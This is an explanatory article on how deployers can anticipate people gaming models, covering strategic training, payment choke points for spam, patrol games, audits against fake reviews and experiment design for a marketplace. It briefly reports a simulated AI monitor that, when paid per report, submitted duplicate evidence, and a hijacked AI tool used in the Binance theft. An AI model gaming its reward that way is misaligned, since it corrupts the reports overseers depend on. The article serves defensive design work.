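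Their method, strategic training, describes an attacker by a function u(y, y′), which is 1 if the attacker gains when the model labels a y as a y′, and 0 otherwise. The deployer lists every such function it considers plausible, and this list is the incentive uncertainty set, U. Training then solves

minimise over f: the maximum over u in U of the average of L( f(x + δ_u), y )

where L is the penalty for a mistake and δ_u is the small alteration that gives an attacker with incentives u the most. If U contains every possible function, this is ordinary adversarial training. If it contains only an attacker who gains from nothing, it is normal training. The method leaves out the attacker's costs, except for a fixed limit on how much an image can change.

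The researchers used a standard collection of small photographs with ten labels, six for animals and four for vehicles. One kind of attacker wants to cross that line, for example by making a dog pass for a truck. Another wants to stay on the same side, by making a dog pass for a cat. The table gives the accuracy of one type of neural network:

| Network trained against | No attack | Attacker crosses the line | Attacker stays on one side | Attacker wants any mistake |
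|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 89.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Crossing the line | 80.3% | 69.8% | 23.8% | 25.0% |
| Staying on one side | 72.2% | 48.5% | 50.9% | 33.7% |
| Any mistake | 67.7% | 56.8% | 46.4% | 39.3% |

A correct assumption raises the accuracy of adversarial training by 13 percentage points against an attacker who crosses the line, and by almost as much when nobody attacks. Across three network types and two image datasets, the gain against this attacker ranged from 6 to 13 points. The gain was usually smaller against an attacker who stays on one side, because similar-looking labels are the easiest to confuse and adversarial training already concentrates on them.

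More precise knowledge of the attacker's goal can help more. On an image dataset with 100 labels, accuracy under attack rose from 31.5% to 61.7% when the deployer knew the one wrong label the attacker wanted for each kind of image.

A wrong assumption about the attacker can lower accuracy more than a right one raises it. If the deployer trains against an attacker who crosses the line but the attacker stays on one side, accuracy is 23.8%, compared with 46.4% under adversarial training. Training against the harder attacker, who stays on one side, is a safer mistake because it loses only about 8 points if the attacker crosses the line. For attacked images alone, a deployer should train against the easier attacker only if it is more than about 63% sure that the attacker will cross the line.

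Ehrenberg and colleagues suggest hedging by including attackers with other incentives in the training. When the original assumption about incentives was right, hedging still beat adversarial training, even if the other attackers made up 80% of the mix. Hedging also reduced the damage when the assumption was wrong, but in the worst case the model remained weaker than an adversarially trained one.

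The attackers in these tests were all programs whose incentives the researchers chose. A deployer has to infer real attackers' incentives from past attacks or from what the attackers could sell. An attacker who learns which mistakes the model doesn't guard against may also look for a way to profit from them.

### Cutting off the money

A deployer can deter an attacker who stops when costs exceed gains without changing the model. Suppose a spammer pays £50 to send a million messages. Filters let 1% through, one in 10,000 people who receive a message buys something, and the spammer earns a £60 commission on that sale. The profit is £10. If a provider with a tenth of all mailboxes blocks every message, revenue falls to £54 and the campaign still makes a profit. If instead a fifth of card payments fail, revenue falls to £48 and the campaign loses money. Sending more messages won't help, because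 costs rise as fast as sales.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of this business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months, traced the sites that sold medicines, replica goods and software, and placed more than 100 orders. Domain names cost less than $1 each in bulk, and web hosting started at about $30 a month. But just three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. Finding another bank took days or weeks, and a seller who lost an account could also lose money the bank held to cover refunds.

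Soon afterwards, owners of well-known brands began buying from these sellers in order to identify their banks, then complaining to Visa and Mastercard. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed what sellers did after an account stopped working:

| Next attempt to buy from the seller | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
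| Payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints seldom closed sellers down, but they usually forced them to change banks. Moving was expensive because the old bank could hold back more than $1 million. Complaints were most effective against counterfeit software, where brand owners pursued every seller and each new account. In six of 16 cases, no purchase succeeded after those complaints. McCoy and colleagues quote a participant in a Russian-language forum who wrote that all such sellers had closed.

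Medicine sellers were richer and faced less thorough pressure. They adapted by screening out possible investigators, for instance by phoning customers or asking for a copy of a driving licence. This protected their bank accounts but drove away real buyers. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were going through after a seller began demanding identification.

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) points out that a lot of spam doesn't sell anything directly, so closing these banks would not have ended spam. A message that tries to steal a password, for example, needs no card payment from the victim. The approach works when attackers share a service that is hard to replace and that someone else controls.

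### Where to send the patrol

Sometimes a defender can't protect everything and has to decide where to send guards or inspectors. Researchers call this a security game. Suppose a company has one guard for two warehouses, with £30,000 of goods in the first and £10,000 in the second. A thief watches for a few weeks and learns the guard's habits. The thief can steal only from a warehouse that is unguarded.

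If the guard always protects the first warehouse, the thief takes £10,000 from the second. If the guard picks one at random with equal odds, the thief goes to the first and gains £15,000 on average. The best plan is to guard the first on 75% of nights, chosen at random, and the second on the rest. The thief can then expect £7,500 from either, so knowing the odds doesn't help. A thief who values the risk of a break-in at £8,000 will stay at home. Los Angeles International Airport had deployed a system based on such games by 2008, according to a paper that Handina and colleagues cite in the study below.

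In practice, the defender may have to predict what each place is worth. Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, show that a more accurate prediction can then lead to a worse result. Their example is a ranger who predicts where elephants will be and plans patrols, while poachers know where the elephants are and how often the ranger visits each area. The ranger's result, when poachers choose a given area, is

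value of the area × (chance of a patrol − chance of no patrol)

One of their proofs uses nine areas with true values of 1, 0, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 1. One prediction gives every area a value of 1. Another puts a value of 9 on the fifth area and 0 on the rest. The table adds the result for a ranger who knows the true values, which follows from the same formula:

| Prediction | Total error | Patrols in the fifth area | Ranger's result |
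|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 37% | −0.79 |
| 1 everywhere | 4 | 11% | −2.33 |
| 9 in the fifth area, 0 elsewhere | 12 | More than 50% | −1 at worst |

A ranger who believes that all areas are equally valuable spreads patrols evenly, so the richest area has a one in nine chance of being patrolled. Poachers go there, and the ranger's expected payoff is 3 × (1/9 − 8/9), or −2.33. A ranger who believes the exaggerated prediction spends most of the time in the richest area. Poachers go somewhere less valuable, where the ranger can lose at most 1. The exaggerated prediction has three times the error but leads to less than half the loss, because it identifies the area that most needs protection.

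A perfect prediction would still have been best here, because a ranger who knows the true values and how poachers will respond can always choose the best patrol plan. Handina and colleagues construct a game in which replacing a true belief with a false one raises a player's payoff from 0.5 to about 0.62, but that player doesn't plan for the other side's response. The false belief happens to commit the player to a move that draws a more helpful response.

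They also tested the idea on the movements of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park in Namibia, with simulated poachers. A model trained only for accuracy had an average error of 0.11 and gave the ranger an average result of −0.83. A model trained alternately for accuracy and for the ranger's result had four times the error but improved the result to −0.17. With passenger numbers at Manhattan subway stations, the same approach reduced the defender's loss by only about 8%.

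The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the setting. These simulated attackers also knew the true values perfectly, whereas real poachers have to guess where the elephants are. A less demanding approach is to train for accuracy as usual but keep the version of the model that does best against simulated attackers. In the elephant test, this barely changed the error but improved the result only to −0.79.

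### Which targets attackers choose

Attackers exploit only a small share of known software flaws. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 flaws had entered public records that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Yet the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026).

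This fits an opponent who picks targets by what they offer, since one who wanted to do as much harm as possible would have little reason to leave so many flaws unexploited. But the total number of flaws has doubled while the share exploited has held steady, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. If attackers had been able to handle only a fixed number, the share would have halved. They may have found more flaws worth exploiting, or exploiting them may have become easier, and the figures don't show which. The figures also leave out attacks that nobody has noticed.

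An organisation that repairs flaws in random order will spend nearly 99% of its effort on ones that nobody exploits. It does better to start with flaws that are easy to exploit and lead to something valuable. But a ranking based only on past attacks will go out of date, because once the flaws attackers prefer are repaired, they will turn to the next most profitable ones.

The largest targets justify a great deal of effort. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). According to a November 2026 Futurism report on Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November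 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that hijacking the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new step and that the others needed no AI.

If $6.3 billion is at stake, an attacker with a one in 100 chance of success could spend up to $63 million on the attempt and still expect to break even. A defence that adds $1 million to the attacker's costs would make little difference. Attackers working for a government may also be less afraid of arrest, one of the main risks that deter ordinary thieves.

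Reducing what an attacker can gain may therefore work better than raising the cost of getting in. If no single breach could release more than $50 million, an attacker facing the same odds could justify spending only $500,000. Likewise, a company's AI tool that can approve large payments is worth a long and expensive attack, but it would be worth much less to an attacker if it could only draft payments and a person really checked them.

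## Building responses into a deployment from the start

A company can limit what a hijacked AI tool could pay out before anyone attacks it. A deployer can plan ahead for applicants, sellers and customers too, in seven steps:

1. List who gains from each output of the model, and by how much.
2. Find the cheapest way to change each input, and what it costs.
3. Flag every input that costs less to fake than the output is worth.
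4. Choose a remedy for each flagged input.
5. Pay people to try to beat the system.
6. Release it in stages, so that whole groups face the new rule together.
7. Watch for people bunching just above thresholds.

A hypothetical marketplace for household goods currently sorts listings by price. It plans to use a model that scores each listing out of 100 based on its average star rating, how many shoppers have saved it to a wish list, and how often orders for it arrive on time. Listings that score at least 80 will appear in a recommended row at the top of the page. The marketplace wants that row to contain goods that buyers will keep.

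### What a place is worth and what it costs to fake

One seller charges £20 for a lamp, spends £13 making and posting it, and pays the marketplace £2, which leaves £5. A month in the recommended row would bring 200 extra sales, so a place there is worth £1,000 a month. Rival sellers gain if the lamp drops out of the row, and might post false complaints about it. Shoppers want the ranking to be right. The marketplace earns about £2 whichever lamp they buy, so its revenue is a poor guide to whether the ranking works.

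The cost of faking an input can be fairly easy to find, because fakes have market prices. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of the daily price of verifying a fake account on more than 500 platforms. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives average prices of $0.12 for Amazon, $0.08 for Shopify and $1.02 for WhatsApp. At the Amazon average, 500 fake accounts that save the lamp to their wish lists would cost $60, or roughly £50.

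Fake reviews cost more, because the reviewer has to buy the product. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through Facebook. The seller repays the reviewer the price, taxes and fees, and sometimes adds $5 to $10, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How Fake Customer Reviews Do and Don't Work*. The £20 the lamp's seller receives from the sale offsets the £20 refund, so each fake review costs the seller £13 for the lamp, £2 for the fee and perhaps £5 for the reviewer. The total of £20 equals the profit from four ordinary sales.

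The lamp has 40 reviews averaging 4.2 stars and needs an average of 4.6 to score 80. Getting there takes 40 fake five-star reviews.

| Input | Cheapest way to fake it | Cost | Flag, if a place is worth £1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish-list saves | 500 fake accounts | About £50 | Yes |
| Star rating | 40 paid reviews | £800 | Yes |
| On-time delivery | Paying couriers to record false times | More than £1,000 | No |

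The comparison should count everything a fake review earns for as long as it works, which the example assumes is one month. Sherry He and colleagues found that ratings on Amazon rose only briefly after sellers bought reviews, but that the manipulation had a large effect on sales. Once sellers stopped buying reviews, their ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for newer products. This suggests that most of the products were poor, so the marketplace should treat fake reviews as more than a form of advertising.

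### Remedies and where they fail

Wish-list saves are so cheap to fake that the marketplace can drop them and lose little. Star ratings contain more information, so it might just reduce their weight. If it cuts the weight by a fifth, the lamp needs 4.7 stars instead of 4.6. That takes 67 fake reviews, which cost £1,340, more than a place is worth. But a new lamp with ten reviews averaging 4.2 needs only 17 fake reviews, which cost £340. The marketplace could require more reviews before it recommends anything, but honest newcomers would have to wait too.

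It can't solve the problem by requiring a higher rating, either, because ratings stop at five stars. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) proves that checking claims is most valuable for inputs like this, which predict quality, are easy to fake and have a ceiling. Without a ceiling, good sellers could distinguish themselves by earning scores too high for cheats to find worth faking.

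Verification means checking that an input is true. If only buyers can post reviews, a fake review costs £20 instead of a few pence. But the paid reviewers on Facebook bought the products, so they would pass this check. Filtering reviews by their wording is also a weak defence. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, Hollenbeck points out that the writers have a strong financial incentive to get past Amazon's filter. Closing the recruiting groups does little to help when new ones replace them almost immediately.

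Delaying rewards gives honest evidence time to arrive. Suppose the marketplace waits until the lamp has 20 more honest reviews before recommending it, and these again average 4.2. The seller then needs 60 fakes instead of 40, and their £1,200 cost exceeds the gain. The delay fails if too few people buy the lamp in the meantime. It can also discourage improvement. *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023) reports a simulation based on mobile games in which giving recent ratings more weight made developers improve their games considerably more often. However, that weighting would also give a recent burst of fake reviews more influence.

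A payment can also bring the seller's interests closer to the buyer's. Suppose the marketplace charges sellers £10 for each return. If buyers return 15% of poor lamps and 3% of good ones, returns from the 200 extra sales cost the poor lamp's seller £300 and the good lamp's seller £60. A place is now worth £700 to the poor lamp's seller, less than the £800 cost of faking. It is still worth £940 to the good lamp's seller, who might therefore buy fake reviews. A subsidy for real improvement, such as free product testing, can also bring the seller's interests closer to the buyer's.

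Payments fail when they reward something that people can produce without doing the job. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, simulated a market in which a monitor gathers evidence to settle contracts. Paying the monitor for each report led it to submit the same evidence repeatedly, and the average number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated market. A marketplace that paid shoppers for every suspicious review they reported could also expect many duplicate reports.

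### How large a penalty an audit needs

Random audits let a deployer check only some cases, but the penalty must be larger to make up for the cheating that goes undetected. Suppose cheating costs nothing and brings a gain of 50, which the cheat keeps even if caught. With a 5% chance of being caught, a penalty of F costs the cheat 0.05 × F on average, so F must be more than 1,000 to deter cheating. If the deployer takes the gain back from anyone it catches, the cheat's expected gain falls to 47.5, and F only has to be more than 950.

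Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give a general condition for deterrence:

p × Δ ≥ D

- p is the chance of catching a fake.
- Δ is the difference between getting away with it and being caught, including both the lost gain and the penalty.
- D is how much better off faking leaves someone than their best honest option, before counting the risk.

In their example, an applicant can fake an asset figure at a cost of 0.2, fake an income at 0.3 or earn a real credential at 0.6. The penalty for being caught is 2. A 5% chance of detection adds an expected 0.1 to the cost of each fake, so the applicant fakes the assets. A 40% chance adds 0.8, so the applicant earns the credential instead. A feature can therefore be easy to game at one institution and not at another, even if faking it costs the same at both.

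In the lamp example, suppose that making a better lamp would cost the seller more than £1,000. Faking then earns £200 after costs. At a 5% detection rate, Δ must be £4,000, which is the lost £1,000 plus a £3,000 penalty. The newcomer with ten reviews needs only ten fakes to reach 4.6 under the original weights, so faking earns it £800. At the same detection rate, the penalty would have to be £15,000, and a new seller would probably abandon the account instead of paying. If the marketplace catches 40% of newcomers who cheat, a £1,000 penalty is enough.

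It can make sure it collects that penalty by taking a £1,000 deposit. If a seller borrows the money at 10% a year, a six-month deposit costs £50. That is modest for an established business, but the requirement excludes an honest newcomer who can't borrow £1,000.

Audits also wrongly flag some honest people. If the marketplace audits 40% of 500 honest newcomers and wrongly flags 2% of those it checks, four lose their deposits. If that audit rate already stops the gaming, doubling it would double the number of false accusations without deterring anyone else. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, when audits make such mistakes, accuracy can peak at the lowest rate that stops the gaming. They also show that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer harsher penalties and fewer checks than would be best for society.

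Some cheating may be worth tolerating, because deterring people who lose little when caught takes many audits. Audits are harder to allocate when people can fake more than one input. A seller who can fake either ratings or delivery records may switch to faking the other if only one is checked. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard when people have overlapping ways to cheat and the number of audits is capped. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a simpler rule for a fixed audit budget. The rule is to audit every report that must be false and to audit each of the other suspicious reports with the same probability.

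### Testing with people who are paid to adapt

The marketplace can run the test in a mock shop, since it can't ask people to buy actual fake reviews. Each participant runs a listing, chooses from a price list of fakes and honest improvements, and keeps a share of the profit. The test should last several rounds and let participants exchange tips, as real sellers do. A comparison group with fixed pay shows how people behave when ranking earns them nothing. A bounty for any trick missing from the price list helps find costs the designers overlooked.

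Such a test shows which route people take when several are open, and whether a remedy leads them to improve or to find another way to fake improvement. It won't show how many real sellers would break the rules, since participants face no legal risk and play for less than £1,000 a month.

AI agents could play more rounds than people at lower cost, but the test is informative only if the agents respond to incentives. Su (2026) found in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that adding incentive wording to prompts had no detectable effect on success in 240 runs on assistant tasks. Promising an agent a bonus in a prompt may therefore be a poor substitute for paying a person. Trivedi and colleagues add that a test with adaptive opponents needs a stated rule for how they adapt and a way to compare results between systems. Otherwise, a new ranking might look better only because it faced weaker opponents.

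### Why an ordinary A/B test can miss the response

An A/B test gives a new version to a random group and compares the results with those of everyone else. Suppose the marketplace shows the new ranking to 1% of shoppers. A place in the recommended row is then worth £10 a month, less than the cost of one fake review, so nobody cheats. Even with half of shoppers in the test, the place is worth £500, and the established seller won't spend £800 to fake it. That seller starts cheating only when more than 80% of shoppers see the new ranking, so the test can show no cheating right up to the full launch.

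A test can also randomise the wrong thing. *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* (Munro, 2020) considers a shop that wants to give coupons only to reluctant buyers. Suppose 50 reluctant shoppers browse slowly and 50 keen ones buy quickly. A coupon earns the shop £5 from each reluctant shopper and loses £5 on each keen one. If the shop tests coupons by giving them out at random, nobody has a reason to browse differently, and the results suggest that coupons for slow browsers will earn £250. Once the shop adopts that rule, 30 keen shoppers slow down to get a coupon, and the shop earns £100.

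Munro showed with paid participants on Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, that tying a valuable treatment to behaviour changes the treatment's measured effects in this way. The proposed alternative is a sequential experiment, in which the deployer launches one rule, measures the result after people have responded and uses it to choose the next rule to try. The best rule may be partly random, because giving coupons to only some slow browsers makes it less worthwhile to pretend to be one. Old records can't replace the experiment because people who started with different features may look identical in them, as *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) points out.

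Competition also causes interference, in which one participant's treatment affects another's results. If the marketplace gives half its lamp sellers a badge, their monthly sales might rise from 100 to 110 while the others' fall to 90. The test would show a gain of 20 sales per seller, but giving every seller a badge would not increase sales. More data may not correct this error. *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?* (2026) reports that one standard kind of estimate, which ignores such market-wide effects, stays biased as the market grows.

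If the recommended row had a fixed number of places, the cutoff score for entering it would rise as sellers adapted. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (2022) models people who respond to the previous round's cutoff, which reflects everyone's earlier behaviour. A trial with a few sellers would barely move the cutoff.

Several designs reduce these problems:

- **Randomise whole groups.** The marketplace can give every shopper in half of its product categories the new ranking, so that sellers there face the full £1,000 incentive. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) cites work at Airbnb in which this kind of grouping cut the bias from interference by 20% or more. Some remains, because shoppers and sellers cross between categories.
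- **Randomise buyers and sellers separately.** In an example in *Regression Adjustments for Double Randomization in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), two of four buyers and four of eight sellers get the treatment, which applies only when both sides have it. Of the 32 possible pairs, eight are treated and 24 are not. Differences among the untreated pairs reveal spillovers, which *Randomization Inference in Two-Sided Market Experiments* (2025) shows how to test for. This still leaves sellers with a weaker incentive than a full launch would.
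- **Vary the rule over time.** This is Munro's approach. It allows everyone to face the same rule, but each trial has to last long enough for people to adapt.

The first design fits the lamp marketplace best. The marketplace could announce the ranking in half the categories, run it for three months and count listings around the threshold. Suppose 60 listings scored 78 or 79 beforehand and 60 scored 80 or 81. If the counts become 20 and 100, about 40 listings have probably moved to reach the row. Bunching alone doesn't prove cheating, because sellers may have improved. If buyers return far more of these 40 products than of those scoring 85, the marketplace should fix the ranking before extending it.

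### Steering systems that learn

Some sellers will leave decisions to software that learns from its results. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) models a deployer that uses payments to influence such an agent while both are still learning. In each round, the deployer offers a payment for each possible action. The agent then chooses an action, which affects both sides' rewards and the situation they face next.

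The deployer first estimates the smallest payment that makes the agent willing to take action a in situation s:

payment(s, a) = max over a′ of [ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q is the agent's total future reward from an action if it chooses well afterwards. Suppose the lamp seller's software earns £1.30 more per order with thin packaging than with sturdy packaging. The marketplace offers £2 per order for sturdy packaging and the software accepts. It then offers £1, which the software refuses, and £1.50, which the software accepts. Repeatedly halving the gap between the highest refused offer and the lowest accepted one soon brings the offer close to £1.30.

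In the second phase, the deployer learns which actions are worth paying for. If sturdy packaging saves the marketplace £3, the marketplace pays the £1.30 and the two sides are £1.70 better off combined. If sturdy packaging saves only £1, the marketplace doesn't pay, and thin packaging is better for the two combined. Helou proves that the average loss in combined welfare shrinks towards zero over time.

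The proof assumes that the agent quickly learns to take good offers and that every situation comes up often enough to test. The first assumption rules out an agent that refuses £1.50 in the hope of getting £2 later, as patient buyers did with pricing algorithms. Helou's simulation gave a polluting agent a fixed subsidy for cleaner actions and didn't test the two-phase method. The subsidy reduced pollution and raised combined welfare, but the researcher had set it to match the agent's known costs.

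Trivedi and colleagues want designers to treat institutions, such as rules for bidding, reputation and communication, as part of an AI system. They argue that competition produces cooperation only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings between identifiable partners and a way to punish bad behaviour. For the lamp marketplace, that would mean designing seller identity checks, audits, deposits and appeals along with the ranking model. Even with a good model, the threat of a bad reputation won't deter a seller who can open a new account for a few pence.

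A simulation by Chen and colleagues gives some support for designing the parts together. Tuning the market's functions together raised their overall measure of market performance by 79% compared with tuning each separately. The gain came from an interaction they hadn't predicted, and the one they had predicted didn't appear. This is a reason to test combinations of rules rather than trust a designer's guess about which ones matter.

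### When planning costs more than it saves

A deployer rarely knows what each input costs to change, but rough figures are enough for many decisions. Wish-list saves, for example, would be a bad input whether they cost £50 or £500 to change. Close cases need measurement. In the Kenyan experiment, guesses understated how much costs differed. A deployer can also learn from its audits. For a single input, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the total loss while learning grows as √T over T rounds if people's gains from cheating are spread smoothly, and as T^(2/3) if they cluster at particular values. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the total loss would be 100 in the first case and about 460 in the second. Learning can take much longer with several inputs.

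Every defence in the lamp example burdens honest people, through longer waits, borrowed deposits or wrongful accusations. The marketplace should therefore add up the burdens on honest sellers. If 500 newcomers each spend £50 on a deposit, the total is £25,000. That is hard to justify for preventing £5,000 of harm to shoppers, even if the marketplace itself pays nothing.

Simple retraining may be enough when little is at stake and the true outcome arrives quickly. The marketplace learns about returns within weeks, so if star ratings stopped predicting returns, a retrained model would give them less weight, though it would do so for honest sellers too. If the marketplace retrains the model once a month, a seller who spends £800 to earn £1,000 has made a profit before the model changes. Retraining is a sensible default for inputs that the third step doesn't flag. For inputs that it does flag,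 retraining is a useful comparison, since training against badly predicted responses can do worse than ignoring them.

In a 2025 survey, Podimata wrote that the field still had to find a concrete application where deployers could use its methods and compare them with other robust algorithms. Podimata suggested recommender systems and health insurance as candidates. For recommender systems, researchers would first have to find out whether users act strategically, what they want and how much they know about the system.

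Yahoo sets reserve prices that account for how bidders will react, and Los Angeles airport has scheduled patrols with a security game. Both are evidence that planning for responses can work in practice, but neither is a classifier that judges applicants. The Kenyan study comes closer, but it was an experiment, not a lender's own system. More recent proposals still rely on simulations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti tested audits that way, and Su leaves live deployment to future work.

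The lamp marketplace could make the comparison Podimata asks for by using a response-aware ranking in some randomly chosen categories and an ordinary, regularly retrained one in the rest. After a year, it could compare return rates, enforcement costs and how many honest newcomers had given up.
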